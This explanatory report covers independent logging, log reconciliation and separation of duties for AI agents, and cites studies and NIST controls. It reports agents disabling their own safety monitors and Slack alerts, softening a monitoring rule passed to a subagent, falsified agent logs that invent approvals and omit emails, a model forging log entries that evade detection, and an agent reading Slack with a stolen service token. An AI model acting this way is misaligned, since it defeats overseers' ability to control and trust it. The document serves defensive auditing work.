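*Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves the signing into a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program's receipts distinguish calls it rejected before they ran from calls that ran and failed, a difference that would matter to someone investigating a payment.

An operator can also record the model's messages and their effects on the machine from within the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) does this without changing the agent's code, by monitoring the agent's network traffic and linking it to the system events that follow.

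The receiving system's records are often the easiest place to start, because banks and mail gateways keep them anyway. Other people usually run these systems, so their records are harder for the agent to influence.

Whoever writes the second log, both logs need enough detail for someone to match them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) separates coverage, which is whether an action appears in a log, from fidelity, which is whether the entry contains enough to reconstruct the action. If the agent's log contains only the words "payment made", it covers the payment to Harlow Paper. But nobody can tell from it whether the agent meant to pay £1,200 or £1,900, so comparing it with the bank statement can't reveal a wrong amount.

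### Comparing the logs in both directions

Reconciliation means checking each of two separately written records against the other to find what either lacks. Suppose purchase order 88 was for only £1,100, and the agent's log of the Harlow Paper run is false in three places.

| Independent log | Agent's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 417: £1,200 due | Read invoice 417: £1,200 due | Match |
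| Looked up purchase order 88: £1,100 agreed | Looked up purchase order 88: £1,200 agreed | Changed |
| No entry | Asked supervisor about invoice 417: approved | Invented |
| Paid Harlow Paper £1,200 | Paid Harlow Paper £1,200 | Match |
| Emailed invoice 417 to an outside address | No entry | Omitted |

The operator first looks in the agent's log for each item in the independent log. This turns up the missing email and the £1,100 figure, which has no exact match. The operator then looks in the independent log for each item in the agent's log, which turns up the invented approval and the false £1,200 figure. Auditors call the first check a test of completeness and the second a test of occurrence.

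A programmer can easily write a check that works in only one direction. Xia and colleagues had two programs that were supposed to confirm that every tool call had a result and every result had a call. Both started from the calls, so when the researchers added a result with no matching call, both accepted it. Different people had written the two programs, but from the same written plan.

Dai and colleagues automated the comparison for five coding harnesses. For each log format, a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code splits the log into items. Each item is a piece of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output. The program then looks for each item's text in the other log, allowing for small differences in formatting.

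Some items have no counterpart for innocent reasons. For example, aider prints an error message when the model formats an edit badly, and its log stores that message as though the model had written it. The researchers therefore keep a list of exemptions based on the log's structure and an item's position in it. They never exempt particular wording, because a harness could disguise a false entry by copying the exempt phrase into it.

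### How well reconciliation worked

The program read each record on its own, as an auditor would, without the unaltered original to help it.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek V4, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with those added later |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
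| Runs with GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The program did far better than any of the readers. In the DeepSeek V4 runs, it found 38 of 43 inventions, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. The human panel caught about a third of the omissions and a quarter of the rewrites in a similar set of altered records.

In the DeepSeek V4 test, the program wrongly flagged about a third of the clean records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. That rate would be a serious nuisance in practice. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run. The harness often has no reason to send that output back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. The researchers had already exempted such outputs for one log format, and after seeing these records they did the same for two more. Together with other late exemptions,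 including the one for aider's error messages, this reduced the false alarms to one. The lower count is weaker evidence of how the program would perform on new records, because the researchers added these exemptions after seeing the results.

The GPT-5.5 test is more convincing because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. There were no false alarms in 84 records, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4%, and the runs were not fully independent because every harness did the same fourteen tasks.

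The false-alarm figures cover only the search for invented and changed items. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 records, all from SWE-agent, but correctly, because those records lacked tool calls.

A program could also avoid false alarms by being too lenient to flag anything. To rule this out, the researchers had the program compare each of 199 clean records with the independent log of a different task, and it flagged all of them.

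The count of 52 for the two harnesses in the last row, Cline and opencode, includes a correction. The researchers' original script could not properly read the text export of opencode's database and found only three of its eight omissions. After they decoded the export, the same check found all eight. Any operator who relies on reconciliation will have to update these rules as harnesses change their log formats.

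Dai and colleagues also tested the program against a deliberate attacker. They gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the independent log, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records. The model wrote new text in 65 of the records, and the program caught all 65 false entries. In the other 35, the model reused something genuine from the same record, and the program missed all 35.

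The reused entries got through because the program checks whether a piece of text appears in the independent log, not how many times. If the Harlow Paper agent really paid £1,200 once, a second copy of that entry would pass the check. The researchers wrote a stricter version in which each item in the independent log can be matched to only one item in the agent's log. After a one-line repair, this version caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test, even though the attacker knew about the repair. But it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean Cline records, while the original had flagged none.

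### When the harness also misleads the model

In these tests, the model received the true result of each tool call and only the log was false. A harness could instead give the model a false result and write the same result in the log. If the bank rejected the Harlow Paper payment and the harness passed "accepted" to the model, a logging proxy would copy "accepted", and its log would contain the same false result as the agent's log.

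Dai and colleagues built a version of this with the harness mini-swe-agent. They added code that replaced the output of a failing software test with passing output before it reached the model or the log. Eleven of the 14 runs had a failing result to replace.

The environment side caught all 11. When a program finishes, it returns an exit code, which is zero for success and nonzero for failure. The second writer recorded each test's exit code directly from the operating system, before the harness could change the result. The harness's log showed a pass where the exit code showed a failure. The same check raised no alarms on 14 ordinary runs.

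The added code did little harm to the work, because the model fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs anyway. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged from the harness's record alone that the fault remained. When it also received the independent log, it wrongly judged the fault fixed in both cases. Two runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an independent log can mislead a reader who doesn't know which parts of it came through the harness.

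An exit code is also limited evidence. It can show that a test failed, but not which part failed or why. A payment program might finish without an error even if it sent the wrong amount, so the bank's own record would be much better evidence of the payment.

### Costs and remaining gaps

In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the independent log needed to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the harness's own records. The researchers stored 2.78 times as much as the harness's records because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step, and the second writer saved each version. The proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond.

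Writing and maintaining the rules would probably cost an operator more than storage would. Someone also has to make sure the harness has no other route to the model or the outside world.

The program can still miss changes to the last output of a run. In the GPT-5.5 test, it missed two alterations, one of which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool output. The exemption that prevents most of the false alarms also hides this kind of change. The exit code can reveal a false pass, but not other false details in the output. For an agent that pays bills, the last output could well be the bank's response, so the operator would also want the bank statement.

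The program also doesn't check the prompts that a harness writes, because there is no independently written version to compare them with. It can't check the agent's reasons either. A proxy can prove that the model wrote "amounts match", and an environment-side log can prove that the agent opened the purchase order, but neither can prove that the agent compared the two amounts before it paid.

All these results come from five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks, with no run longer than seven minutes. Longer runs may be harder to reconcile, for instance because some harnesses replace earlier messages with summaries. The researchers or their attacking model made nearly all the alterations on purpose, usually one per record. Nobody has measured how well reconciliation works on agents that send emails or move money, or on an agent that falsified its log on its own initiative.

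### An email claim checked against three logs

In the coding tests, one operator recorded both sides of every run, but a company checking an ordinary business claim may have to combine evidence from several systems, and some of it may be missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* works through a teaching example of this. The records are invented and no real agent was involved, so the example illustrates how to reach a verdict but does not measure how often the method succeeds.

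A firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim because it doesn't specify a period, what counts as approval or which records would verify it. The auditor and the firm therefore agree on a narrower claim: before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a person had approved that recipient and that attachment.

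Three systems hold the relevant records. The agent writes its own log. An authorisation server, which the agent doesn't control, records each approval as a "grant" that names the recipient and includes a fingerprint of the attachment. A mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs each delivery and computes its own fingerprint of each attachment.

The auditor also fixes the rule for the verdict before opening any of the logs.

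| Verdict on the March claim | What the records must show |
|---|---|
| Supported | The gateway's log covers every such email in March, and each one has a matching grant |
| Contradicted | The agent sent at least one such email without a grant, and the grant log is complete for the period when someone could have approved it |
| Undecidable | Anything else, in which case the auditor names the missing record |

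At first, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, even though its task involved only one outside lawyer. The configuration doesn't show what the agent did, so the auditor can't yet tell whether the March claim is true.

The auditor then obtains the logs and examines an email of 4 March. The agent's log links the email to a grant. The authorisation server recorded a person approving that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, to the same recipient and with the same attachment fingerprint. The auditor can therefore confirm that this email followed the policy without relying on the agent's log alone.

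One email that matches a grant is not enough to support a claim about the whole month. If the gateway's log were complete and every other delivery in it matched a grant in the same way, the verdict would be "supported". As in any test of completeness, the auditor has to start from the gateway's list, not the agent's.

Next, the auditor finds an email of 6 March to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window, but it doesn't cite a grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant for it. This contradicts the March claim, because one unapproved email makes "every" false, however many others had approval.

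The verdict stands even if the firm objects that a person clicked "confirm", because the only record of that click comes from the agent's own interface and the policy requires a grant from the authorisation server. The user may still have intended to send the email, and the verdict doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

The agent's log again cites no grant for another email, but the firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour while moving it to new storage. The lost log may have recorded a grant, so the auditor cannot call the email a violation. The auditor gives a verdict of undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

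Finally, the auditor checks the agent's log as a whole. The firm has signed it and protected it with a hash chain, and both the signature and the chain verify. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. As expected from the proofs about hash chains, nothing in the verified log pointed to a fourth email.

The authorisation server has no grant for the fourth email either, but this may not be another violation, because people at the firm can also use the agent's mail account. The agent may have sent the email without logging it, someone may have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain, or an employee may have sent the email by hand. If an employee sent it, the agent's log isn't missing anything and the March claim doesn't cover the email. The verdict therefore stays undecidable until another record shows who sent it. The sender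 could have been identified if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, or if only the agent could use the mail account.

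## Dividing the power to act, to record and to change the recording

The gateway logged the fourth email correctly, but the firm had let the agent and its employees share one mail account. An independent log depends on decisions like this about who can act, who writes the log, and who can change how it works.

### Clark and Wilson's rules

In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that armies mainly need computer security to keep secrets, while businesses mainly need it to stop people from changing data improperly. Bookkeepers had been trying to prevent such changes for centuries.

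Clark and Wilson use a purchase as their example. Different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so that no one person can pay a fake supplier.

Clark and Wilson turned this practice into nine rules for computer systems. The ones most relevant to an agent's log are, in plain words:

- Users can change protected data only through approved programs.
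- The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and somebody checks that this list keeps conflicting duties apart.
- Every approved program writes enough to an append-only log for a reader to reconstruct what it did.
- Anyone who can approve a program, or change who may use it, cannot run that program.

An agent that can edit its harness's code or logging settings breaks the last rule, because it both uses the program and decides how the program works.

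The rules also rely on people checking each program in advance. That is realistic for a payment program, which should do the same thing every time, but not for a language model, whose output varies. An operator who applies the rules should therefore treat the model as a user. In their comparison with operating systems, Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user, and the harness controls its access to everything else.

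### Seven duties

GAO lists authority, custody and accounting as the duties to keep separate for a payment. The list for an agent's log must be longer, because someone also has to configure the recorder (the software that writes the log) and eventually delete old entries.

| Duty | In the Harlow Paper payment | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Asking to pay £1,200 against invoice 417 | The agent |
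| Approving | Checking the request against purchase order 88 and agreeing to it | A supervisor |
| Executing | Sending the instruction to the bank | A payment service with its own bank login |
| Recording | Logging the request, the approval and the bank's response | A second writer |
| Configuring the recorder | Choosing which events it logs and who receives alerts | The security team |
| Deleting records | Removing entries that the company no longer needs | Two people acting together |
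| Reviewing | Comparing the log with the bank statement | An internal auditor who can read the log but not change it |

A small company doesn't need a different person for every row. The agent should hold only the first duty, and nobody should be able to both do something and remove the evidence of it. For example, the supervisor could reasonably review the log of reminders the agent sends to customers, but should not be the only reviewer of payments the supervisor approved.

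NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of security measures, covers this division in control AC-5, "separation of duties". The control requires organisations to identify which duties need separating and set access permissions to match. In one of NIST's examples, the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit function. Otherwise, an administrator could give themselves access to a payment system, use it, and delete the record.

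NIST wrote AC-5 for individuals and roles, so applying it to agents is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because the next control in the catalogue, which limits users to the access they need, explicitly covers programs acting on a user's behalf.

Deletion belongs on the list because operators have good reasons to delete logs, which cost money to store and often contain personal information. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years.

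Under these retention periods, an agent that can choose an entry's category can shorten the time the entry is kept without having permission to delete anything. If the company had classed the purchase order lookup in the Harlow Paper log as debugging information, that entry would already have been deleted when somebody opened the log a month after the payment.

### Removing each ability

An agent can spoil its log by editing entries, suppressing them or selecting what to record. Each ability needs its own countermeasure.

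| Ability | Design that removes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | The recorder runs under another identity, which has permission to insert entries but not to change or delete them | False entries, if the agent supplies their content; changes by the operator's administrators |
| Suppressing | The platform switches the recorder on for every run, and people configure it from outside the agent's reach | Runs that start outside the platform |
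| Selecting | A gateway automatically captures every action that passes through it | Actions that take another route; the agent's own reasons and final report |

Insert-only permission is a standard database feature. It lets the recorder's account add a row for the Harlow Paper payment but not change the amount from £1,100 to £1,200 afterwards. The agent has no database account, so it can't get around the restriction by connecting directly.

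NIST's control AU-9 lists several ways to protect audit information. An organisation can put the log on a physically separate machine, preferably one with a different operating system, so that a single software flaw doesn't expose both the agent's machine and the log. It can also require two authorised people to agree before anyone deletes or moves records, and limit other privileged users to reading them.

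Write-once storage is another option in AU-9, and AWS recommends its own version for logs kept for compliance. But NIST notes that this doesn't protect an entry until it reaches the storage. If the harness generates entries and sends them to the storage in hourly batches, the agent has up to an hour to change them.

AU-9 also includes an argument similar to the auditors' argument about management override. NIST warns that people with privileged access to a system that audits their work may make the audit information less reliable by inhibiting the auditing or modifying the records. The remedy is to separate audit-related privileges from other privileges. An agent that repairs servers may need powerful access to them, but it doesn't need access to their audit settings.

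Protecting those settings is the main defence against suppression. NIST counts log settings as audit information, alongside the records, and allows only designated people to choose which events the system logs. It also requires the organisation to explain why the chosen events would be enough to investigate an incident. That requirement would help with the unlogged email of the Harlow Paper invoice, because somebody would have had to explain why the log for an agent with email access didn't need to include emails.

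The recorder should log events automatically rather than rely on the agent to select them. AWS describes two automatic recorders of its own. One captures tool calls and reasoning for agents that run on its agent platform, and the other captures the calls those agents make to AWS services. The second would not capture a payment through an outside bank, so the paper-buying company would still need a gateway or the bank's records. AWS gives no measurements of how complete either recorder is in practice.

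AWS also recommends a field for the agent's reasons, but capturing them automatically doesn't make them true.

### A test of four separated roles

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system that divides several of these duties and measured how well it stopped dangerous actions. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate follows fixed rules, so the same request gets the same decision whichever model made it.

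Jing prepared 313 test cases:

- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous actions
- 122 dangerous actions in disguise
- 31 attempts to misuse an approval
- 32 cases in which part of the system was already broken

The headline result concerns the disguised actions. Five of them could never have run on the test machine, which leaves 117.

| Set-up | Disguised dangerous actions let through | Ordinary tasks refused |
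|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| A simple gate | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox restricts what a program can do on a computer, such as which files it can change. It stopped 27 of the 36 disguised actions that the four roles had let through. The sandbox also caused every refusal of ordinary work, mostly because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of places where the agent could write. Aligning the lists might recover some of those tasks, though Jing did not test this. The 11.1% represents only six tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 22%.

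The experiment supports checking actions outside the model, but it is weaker evidence for separating the roles. Several features changed at once between the simple gate and the full design, and Jing did not compare the four roles with one program that performed the same checks. The deployed version had a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous actions, so the 7.7% is not a reliable rate for every kind of dangerous action.

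However, Jing scored the system harshly, counting an action as allowed whenever the gate referred it to a person, assuming that an agent working alone might approve its own request. A company whose supervisors read these requests and refuse the bad ones should do better.

The last row of the table comes partly from a model of how the sandbox would behave. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox, on a copy of the system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The model had predicted an effect for only 3.0% of those 66, and for none of the five, so the closeness of 7.6% to the table's 7.7% does not show that the model was accurate.

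A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox works. When Jing switched it off, 45 of 88 actions went from refused to executed, and none went the other way.

The most important limitation for an agent's log is that Jing assumes the agent cannot change the gate, its rules or the log, so the study doesn't measure whether separation keeps a log safe from tampering. The assumption depends on the sandbox, which failed in one of the real runs to stop a deletion outside the agent's workspace. In an early trial with the sandbox off, two test actions reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored. An operator who copies this design should test whether the agent can reach the log before relying on it.

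Jing also tested whether instructions alone are enough. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and then judged 150 cases five times each. Together they let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions (349 of 447 usable answers).

This figure needs the same caution as the others, because a model that asked for confirmation counted as letting the action through. The instruction arguably required it to ask, so with a careful person answering, the rate of unapproved execution would be lower than this figure. The models were also inconsistent, and all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, even on the setting meant to minimise variation.

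### Why approvals need an independent record

In Jing's system, an approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run and works only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests showed they were needed. Rechecking the file just before execution let the system block 90.3% of attempts to misuse an approval, up from 61.3%.

These restrictions make an approval harder to misuse, but an auditor also needs evidence that a person gave it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves a result about such evidence, using the same model of an audited party and independent writers as in its proofs about hash chains.

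**Corollary 2.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect. If the independent records lack such an approval for at least one action, a sound rule never returns "supported".

Suppose the policy requires a supervisor to approve every payment, including its payee and amount. The agent's log contains the line "supervisor approved £1,200 to Harlow Paper", and no other system recorded the approval. The supervisor may have approved the payment, or the harness may have written the line without any approval. The bank's record shows only the payment, so the verdict has to be "undecidable".

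The corollary also applies if an independent record exists but lacks a detail. Say the authorisation server recorded that the supervisor approved a payment to Harlow Paper, but not the amount. The server's entry would be the same whether the supervisor approved £1,200 or approved £1,100 and the agent paid £100 too much.

The approval record therefore has to include whatever the policy requires a person to approve. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that a current IETF draft on agent identity doesn't ensure this, because its minimum list of log fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

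A supervisor could approve a list of twenty payments at once instead of approving each one separately, as long as the server records each payee and amount. This may be safer, because people who approve requests one after another can start accepting whatever the machine proposes. An independent approval record shows what the supervisor agreed to, although no approval record can show whether the supervisor understood the request.

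The same records can also prevent unapproved actions. In the March email example, the gateway logged deliveries without checking for approval, so the auditor found the unapproved email to the press only after it had been delivered. If the gateway had first checked for a matching grant, it could have refused to deliver the email. The payment service can do the same for Harlow Paper by refusing any payment whose payee or amount differs from the approval.

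### When agents approve one another

Human approval is slow, so an operator may want a second agent to do it. Jing notes that Microsoft's guidance on AI agents cites financial firms where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. But Jing also quotes a warning from the company Kovrr that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

Suppose the Harlow Paper agent starts a second agent, tells it that the invoice matches the order, and asks it to approve the payment. The second agent has no reason to doubt this and approves. The log now contains a request and an approval under two different names, although the first agent in effect approved its own request.

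One of OpenAI's October cases shows that a second agent may add little as a check. Help Net Security reports that the agent that turned off the Slack alerts had first discussed them with a subagent, an agent under its direction. The subagent warned against silencing them. The parent agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to silence them, and the subagent complied. The subagent's objection had no effect because it took its instructions from the parent agent.

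An operator can reasonably treat a second agent as a separate approver only if the first doesn't start it, choose it or write its instructions. The second agent should also get the invoice and purchase order from the systems that hold them, not from the first agent's summary. A simple way to enforce part of this is to treat an agent and all its subagents as a single party, which can propose payments but never approve them.

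Even then, two copies of the same model may make the same mistake. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for sensitive jobs, so that anyone planning a fraud can't be sure of having an accomplice in the right place. Random assignment could similarly prevent two particular agents from always approving each other's requests. It doesn't help if every available approver would miss the same problem, so the operator would then need a different model, a fixed rule or a person to check requests.

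Jing excluded collusion between agents from the study, so its results don't show how well agents check one another. Until somebody measures this, a person should probably approve any payment the company could not afford to get wrong. The policy in the March email example is stricter, because it doesn't count any grant an agent obtains for itself.

### Subagents, new programs and shared credentials

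Subagents complicate recording as well as approval, because a recorder attached to one agent may miss the work that agent delegates, and the rules about recording can change as agents pass them on. In OpenAI's other October case, an agent had been told never to disable the monitor. When it handed the job to a subagent, it softened this instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the code it was copying. Both agents then read that as permission to remove the monitor.

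According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI found that the agents in both cases had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. A clearer instruction might have helped, but a subagent can only follow the version it receives. A setting that neither the subagent nor the agent instructing it can change doesn't depend on the instruction being passed on correctly.

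New programs need the same treatment. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) says that agents launched software with monitoring switched off, and describes these cases as a gap in OpenAI's oversight. An operator can close this kind of gap by letting agents launch programs only through a service that the platform team runs. That service can attach a recorder to each program and block any program that doesn't have one.

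OpenAI similarly plans to require a safety case for monitoring (an evidence-based argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that does not meet this requirement. It has also updated Auto-Review, which checks its internal coding agents' actions, to block attempts to disable monitoring. The automatic termination is probably more reliable, because Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get round security and neither October run was automatically stopped.

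Shared logins, like the mail account behind the fourth email, make separate recorders much less useful. Pirch and colleagues explain that OpenClaw-style assistants need their users' account credentials to act for them. If a parent agent and five subagents all use the user's account, an entry could have come from any of seven senders.

Each agent and subagent should therefore have its own identity, and the gateway should record which one made each request. Temporary credentials that cover only the current task limit the damage if an agent misuses them. The Harlow Paper agent doesn't need the bank login, because the payment service holds it. No agent should be able to read the recorder's credentials, since it could then write entries in the recorder's name.

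A log that gives agents and services separate identities can still mislead if an agent can use a service's identity. In the simulated task where GPT-6 Astra found a running service's token and used it to read Slack messages, a log that identified users by their tokens would have attributed the access to the service. An operator has to protect such tokens from the agent as carefully as the log itself.

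### When the recorder fails

A recorder can also run out of space, lose its connection or crash. If the agent keeps working in the meantime, the company has no independent log of that period, even though nobody tampered with anything.

NIST's control AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails and lets the organisation choose any further response, such as shutting the system down, running it with limited functions or switching to a backup recorder. NIST also mentions overwriting the oldest records when storage is full, but this suits agents badly because a busy agent would eventually erase the records of its own earlier actions.

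A full shutdown protects the log, but a broken disk could then stop a company from paying anyone. NIST acknowledges that an organisation may prefer to keep part of the system running. The paper-buying company could let its agent keep reading invoices but block payments and outgoing emails until the recorder works again.

The payment service should also log the £1,200 payment first, and instruct the bank only after the recorder confirms that it has saved the entry. If the recorder then fails, the log still contains a payment with no result, so a reviewer knows to ask the bank about it. If the service logged payments only after sending them, the same failure would leave this payment out of the log.

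Jing tested how the system behaved when parts of it were broken, for example when the rules were missing or the log could not be written to. The system stopped safely 87.5% of the time. An earlier run gave 81.2% only because one of the deliberate faults had silently stopped working after a change to the code. Operators running such tests should confirm that each fault occurred.

Stopping on failure also requires the system to notice the failure. When Jing had several programs write to the same log at once, records disappeared without warning:

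| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

No agent had attacked the log, and tests that wrote entries one at a time had shown complete coverage. An operator whose agent starts subagents could easily create these conditions without realising it. Jing fixed the problem by making the programs write one at a time, which eliminated the losses in repeated tests but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

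Some entries were also garbled, and the software that read the log skipped them without reporting it. Jing's remedy is a separate check that counts the garbled lines. An operator could also have each program number its own entries before sending them to the recorder. If the payment service sends entries 1 to 50 and the log contains only 49 of them, the missing number shows which entry to look for.

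## Who can alter the independent log, and what the rules require

Numbering the entries reveals a missing one only if nobody can renumber the rest. An agent without access to the independent log can't renumber them, but the operator who runs the log usually can.

### How an operator can override its own log

In Dai and colleagues' system, the programs that write the independent log have permission to add rows but not to change or delete them. A trigger, which is a rule built into the database, also blocks any edit or deletion. But the operator owns the table, so it can remove the trigger or empty the table.

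Suppose purchase order 88 was for £1,100, the agent paid £1,200, and the independent log records both amounts correctly. The operations director has told the board that the agent doesn't make such mistakes. The director asks the database administrator to remove the trigger, change £1,100 to £1,200 and put the trigger back. If the administrator makes the same change to the agent's log, the two logs will agree and reconciliation won't reveal the overpayment.

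This is management override in the original sense, because the director used authority over the people who keep the records to hide the agent's mistake. The agent itself did nothing to hide it.

Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest. They acknowledge that without an outside copy, the independent log is only a consistency check under the operator's control. That may be enough for a company that wants to find its own agents' mistakes, but not for a customer or regulator who suspects the company.

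### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it proves | Whom the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A separate log administrator | Nothing by itself, though the team that runs the agent can no longer alter the log alone | The administrator, and any manager with authority over both |
| Two-person deletion | Two people agreed to each recorded deletion | At least one of the two, and whoever can change the rule |
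| A checkpoint held outside the organisation | The entries have not changed since the checkpoint | The holder of the checkpoint |
| Records kept by a third party | The events that reached the third party, as it recorded them | The third party |

A separate log administrator stops the agent's team from quietly changing its own record, but does little against a director with authority over both the team and the administrator. WorldCom's internal auditors reported mainly to the chief financial officer, who asked them to delay their review. The log administrator should therefore report to someone with no stake in how well the agent appears to perform, such as the board's audit committee.

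Requiring two people to approve a deletion works best when they decide independently. If each would go along with one improper request in ten, both would agree to about one in a hundred. But if both work for the director who makes the request, whatever persuades one will probably persuade the other, and both could agree to nearly one in ten. The rule also has to cover the log's settings, because an administrator who can remove the trigger without a second person's approval can then delete rows without it too.

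An outside checkpoint can expose a change to the log even if everyone inside the company agreed to it, though it doesn't prevent the change. Dai and colleagues used a public service to timestamp the latest hash in their log, which would expose a rebuilt hash chain.

Somebody outside the company has to keep the stamp. If only the operator has it, the operator can throw it away, rebuild the log and get a new stamp. The new stamp would carry a later date, but a reader who had never seen the old one might assume the company rarely stamps its log.

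The fingerprints also have to cover everything that matters. In Dai and colleagues' log, they cover an entry's text and position but not its time, so the operator could change the time without breaking the chain. A director could use this to make a December payment look like a January one, unless a stamp from December already covered the entry. The researchers note that including the time would take only a tiny code change.

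No checkpoint covers an event that the operator never logged, for instance because it switched the recorder off before an embarrassing run. To find such an event, an auditor needs records from outside the organisation. The bank's statement would show £1,200 leaving the account, and Harlow Paper should have its own copy of the purchase order. The auditor should get these records directly from the bank and Harlow Paper, because the director could alter anything that passes through the company.

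Outside records are more useful if they identify the agent. In their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so the receiving site can verify where they came from. Similar signatures on the March emails might have shown whether the agent or an employee sent the fourth one.

### Copies kept by the model provider

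When an agent uses a commercial model, every request goes to the model's provider, so an outsider already receives much of what a log would record. Dai and colleagues tested whether the provider's copies could stand in for the operator's log. After 84 coding runs with GPT-5.5, they retrieved the stored copies of all 708 model calls. Every copy matched the independent log byte for byte, both in what the harness sent and in what the model returned. In all 84 runs, reconciling the harness's records against the provider's copies gave the same findings as reconciling them against the independent log.

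An auditor with those copies could therefore spot any later change to the logged calls. But nobody tampered with the independent log in this test, so the test shows that the provider's copies were accurate enough to use but not how well they would work against an operator trying to bypass them.

The test also covered only one provider, and the results were less complete for two harnesses that the researchers added later:

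| Harness | Model calls | Copies the provider returned | Copies that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| aider, mini-swe-agent and SWE-agent | 708 | 708 | 708 |
| Cline | 268 | 192 (72%) | 192 |
| opencode | 316 | 234 (74%) | 234 |

Cline and opencode stream their requests and the other three don't, which may explain the difference. Either way, 158 calls had no outside copy. An operator who knew which calls these were could alter their log entries, and checking the log against the provider's copies would not reveal the change.

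Dai and colleagues looked up each of the 708 copies by its ID within 24 hours. An auditor who arrives a month later would need to know how long the provider keeps copies and whether the customer can delete them. The auditor should also get a list of calls directly from the provider, because an operator that supplies the IDs can leave out the calls it wants to hide, just as a finance director can leave an entry off a list.

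The provider's copies also have the same gaps as a logging proxy's, because both contain only what passes between the harness and the model. If the harness made a payment without involving the model, the provider would have no record of it.

Some operators have no outside provider. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own servers holds every copy of the log. So does an AI developer that uses its own models internally, as OpenAI did in its October incidents.

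### Collusion

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assumes that an independent writer is outside the audited party's control. In its March email example, the firm's identity team exports the approvals and its IT team exports the delivery log. Neither team runs the agent, so the firm's internal auditor can reasonably rely on them. An outside regulator has more reason to doubt them, because one executive may be able to instruct both teams and the team that runs the agent.

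The regulator can deal with this by treating the whole firm as the audited party. That party could have sent another unapproved email and removed it from all three logs, so by Corollary 1 a sound rule never returns "supported" on those logs alone. Evidence against the firm in the logs keeps most of its value, because the firm had a strong reason to remove it and didn't.

A regulator who wants to reach "supported" needs records from someone the firm can't instruct, such as an outside company that handles all the firm's external email. The firm could try to persuade that company to collude. This is harder than instructing an employee because the company would be risking its own business, though less so if the firm is one of its largest customers. Using two outsiders who have no dealings with each other would make collusion harder still.

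### The privacy cost of outside copies

An agent's log may contain customers' messages, bank details and anything else that passed through its tools. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs can become targets for attackers because they may hold sensitive user and tool inputs. Each full copy given to an outsider is another place that information could leak from. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, restates that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, so a company can't use its logging duties as a reason to ignore that law.

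A checkpoint avoids most of the problem because its holder receives only a fingerprint. For a second writer's log, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends keeping only the fields needed to decide the claim, and limiting who can read them and for how long. To check the Harlow Paper payment, an outsider would need the payee, the amount and the purchase order number, but not the emails about the delivery.

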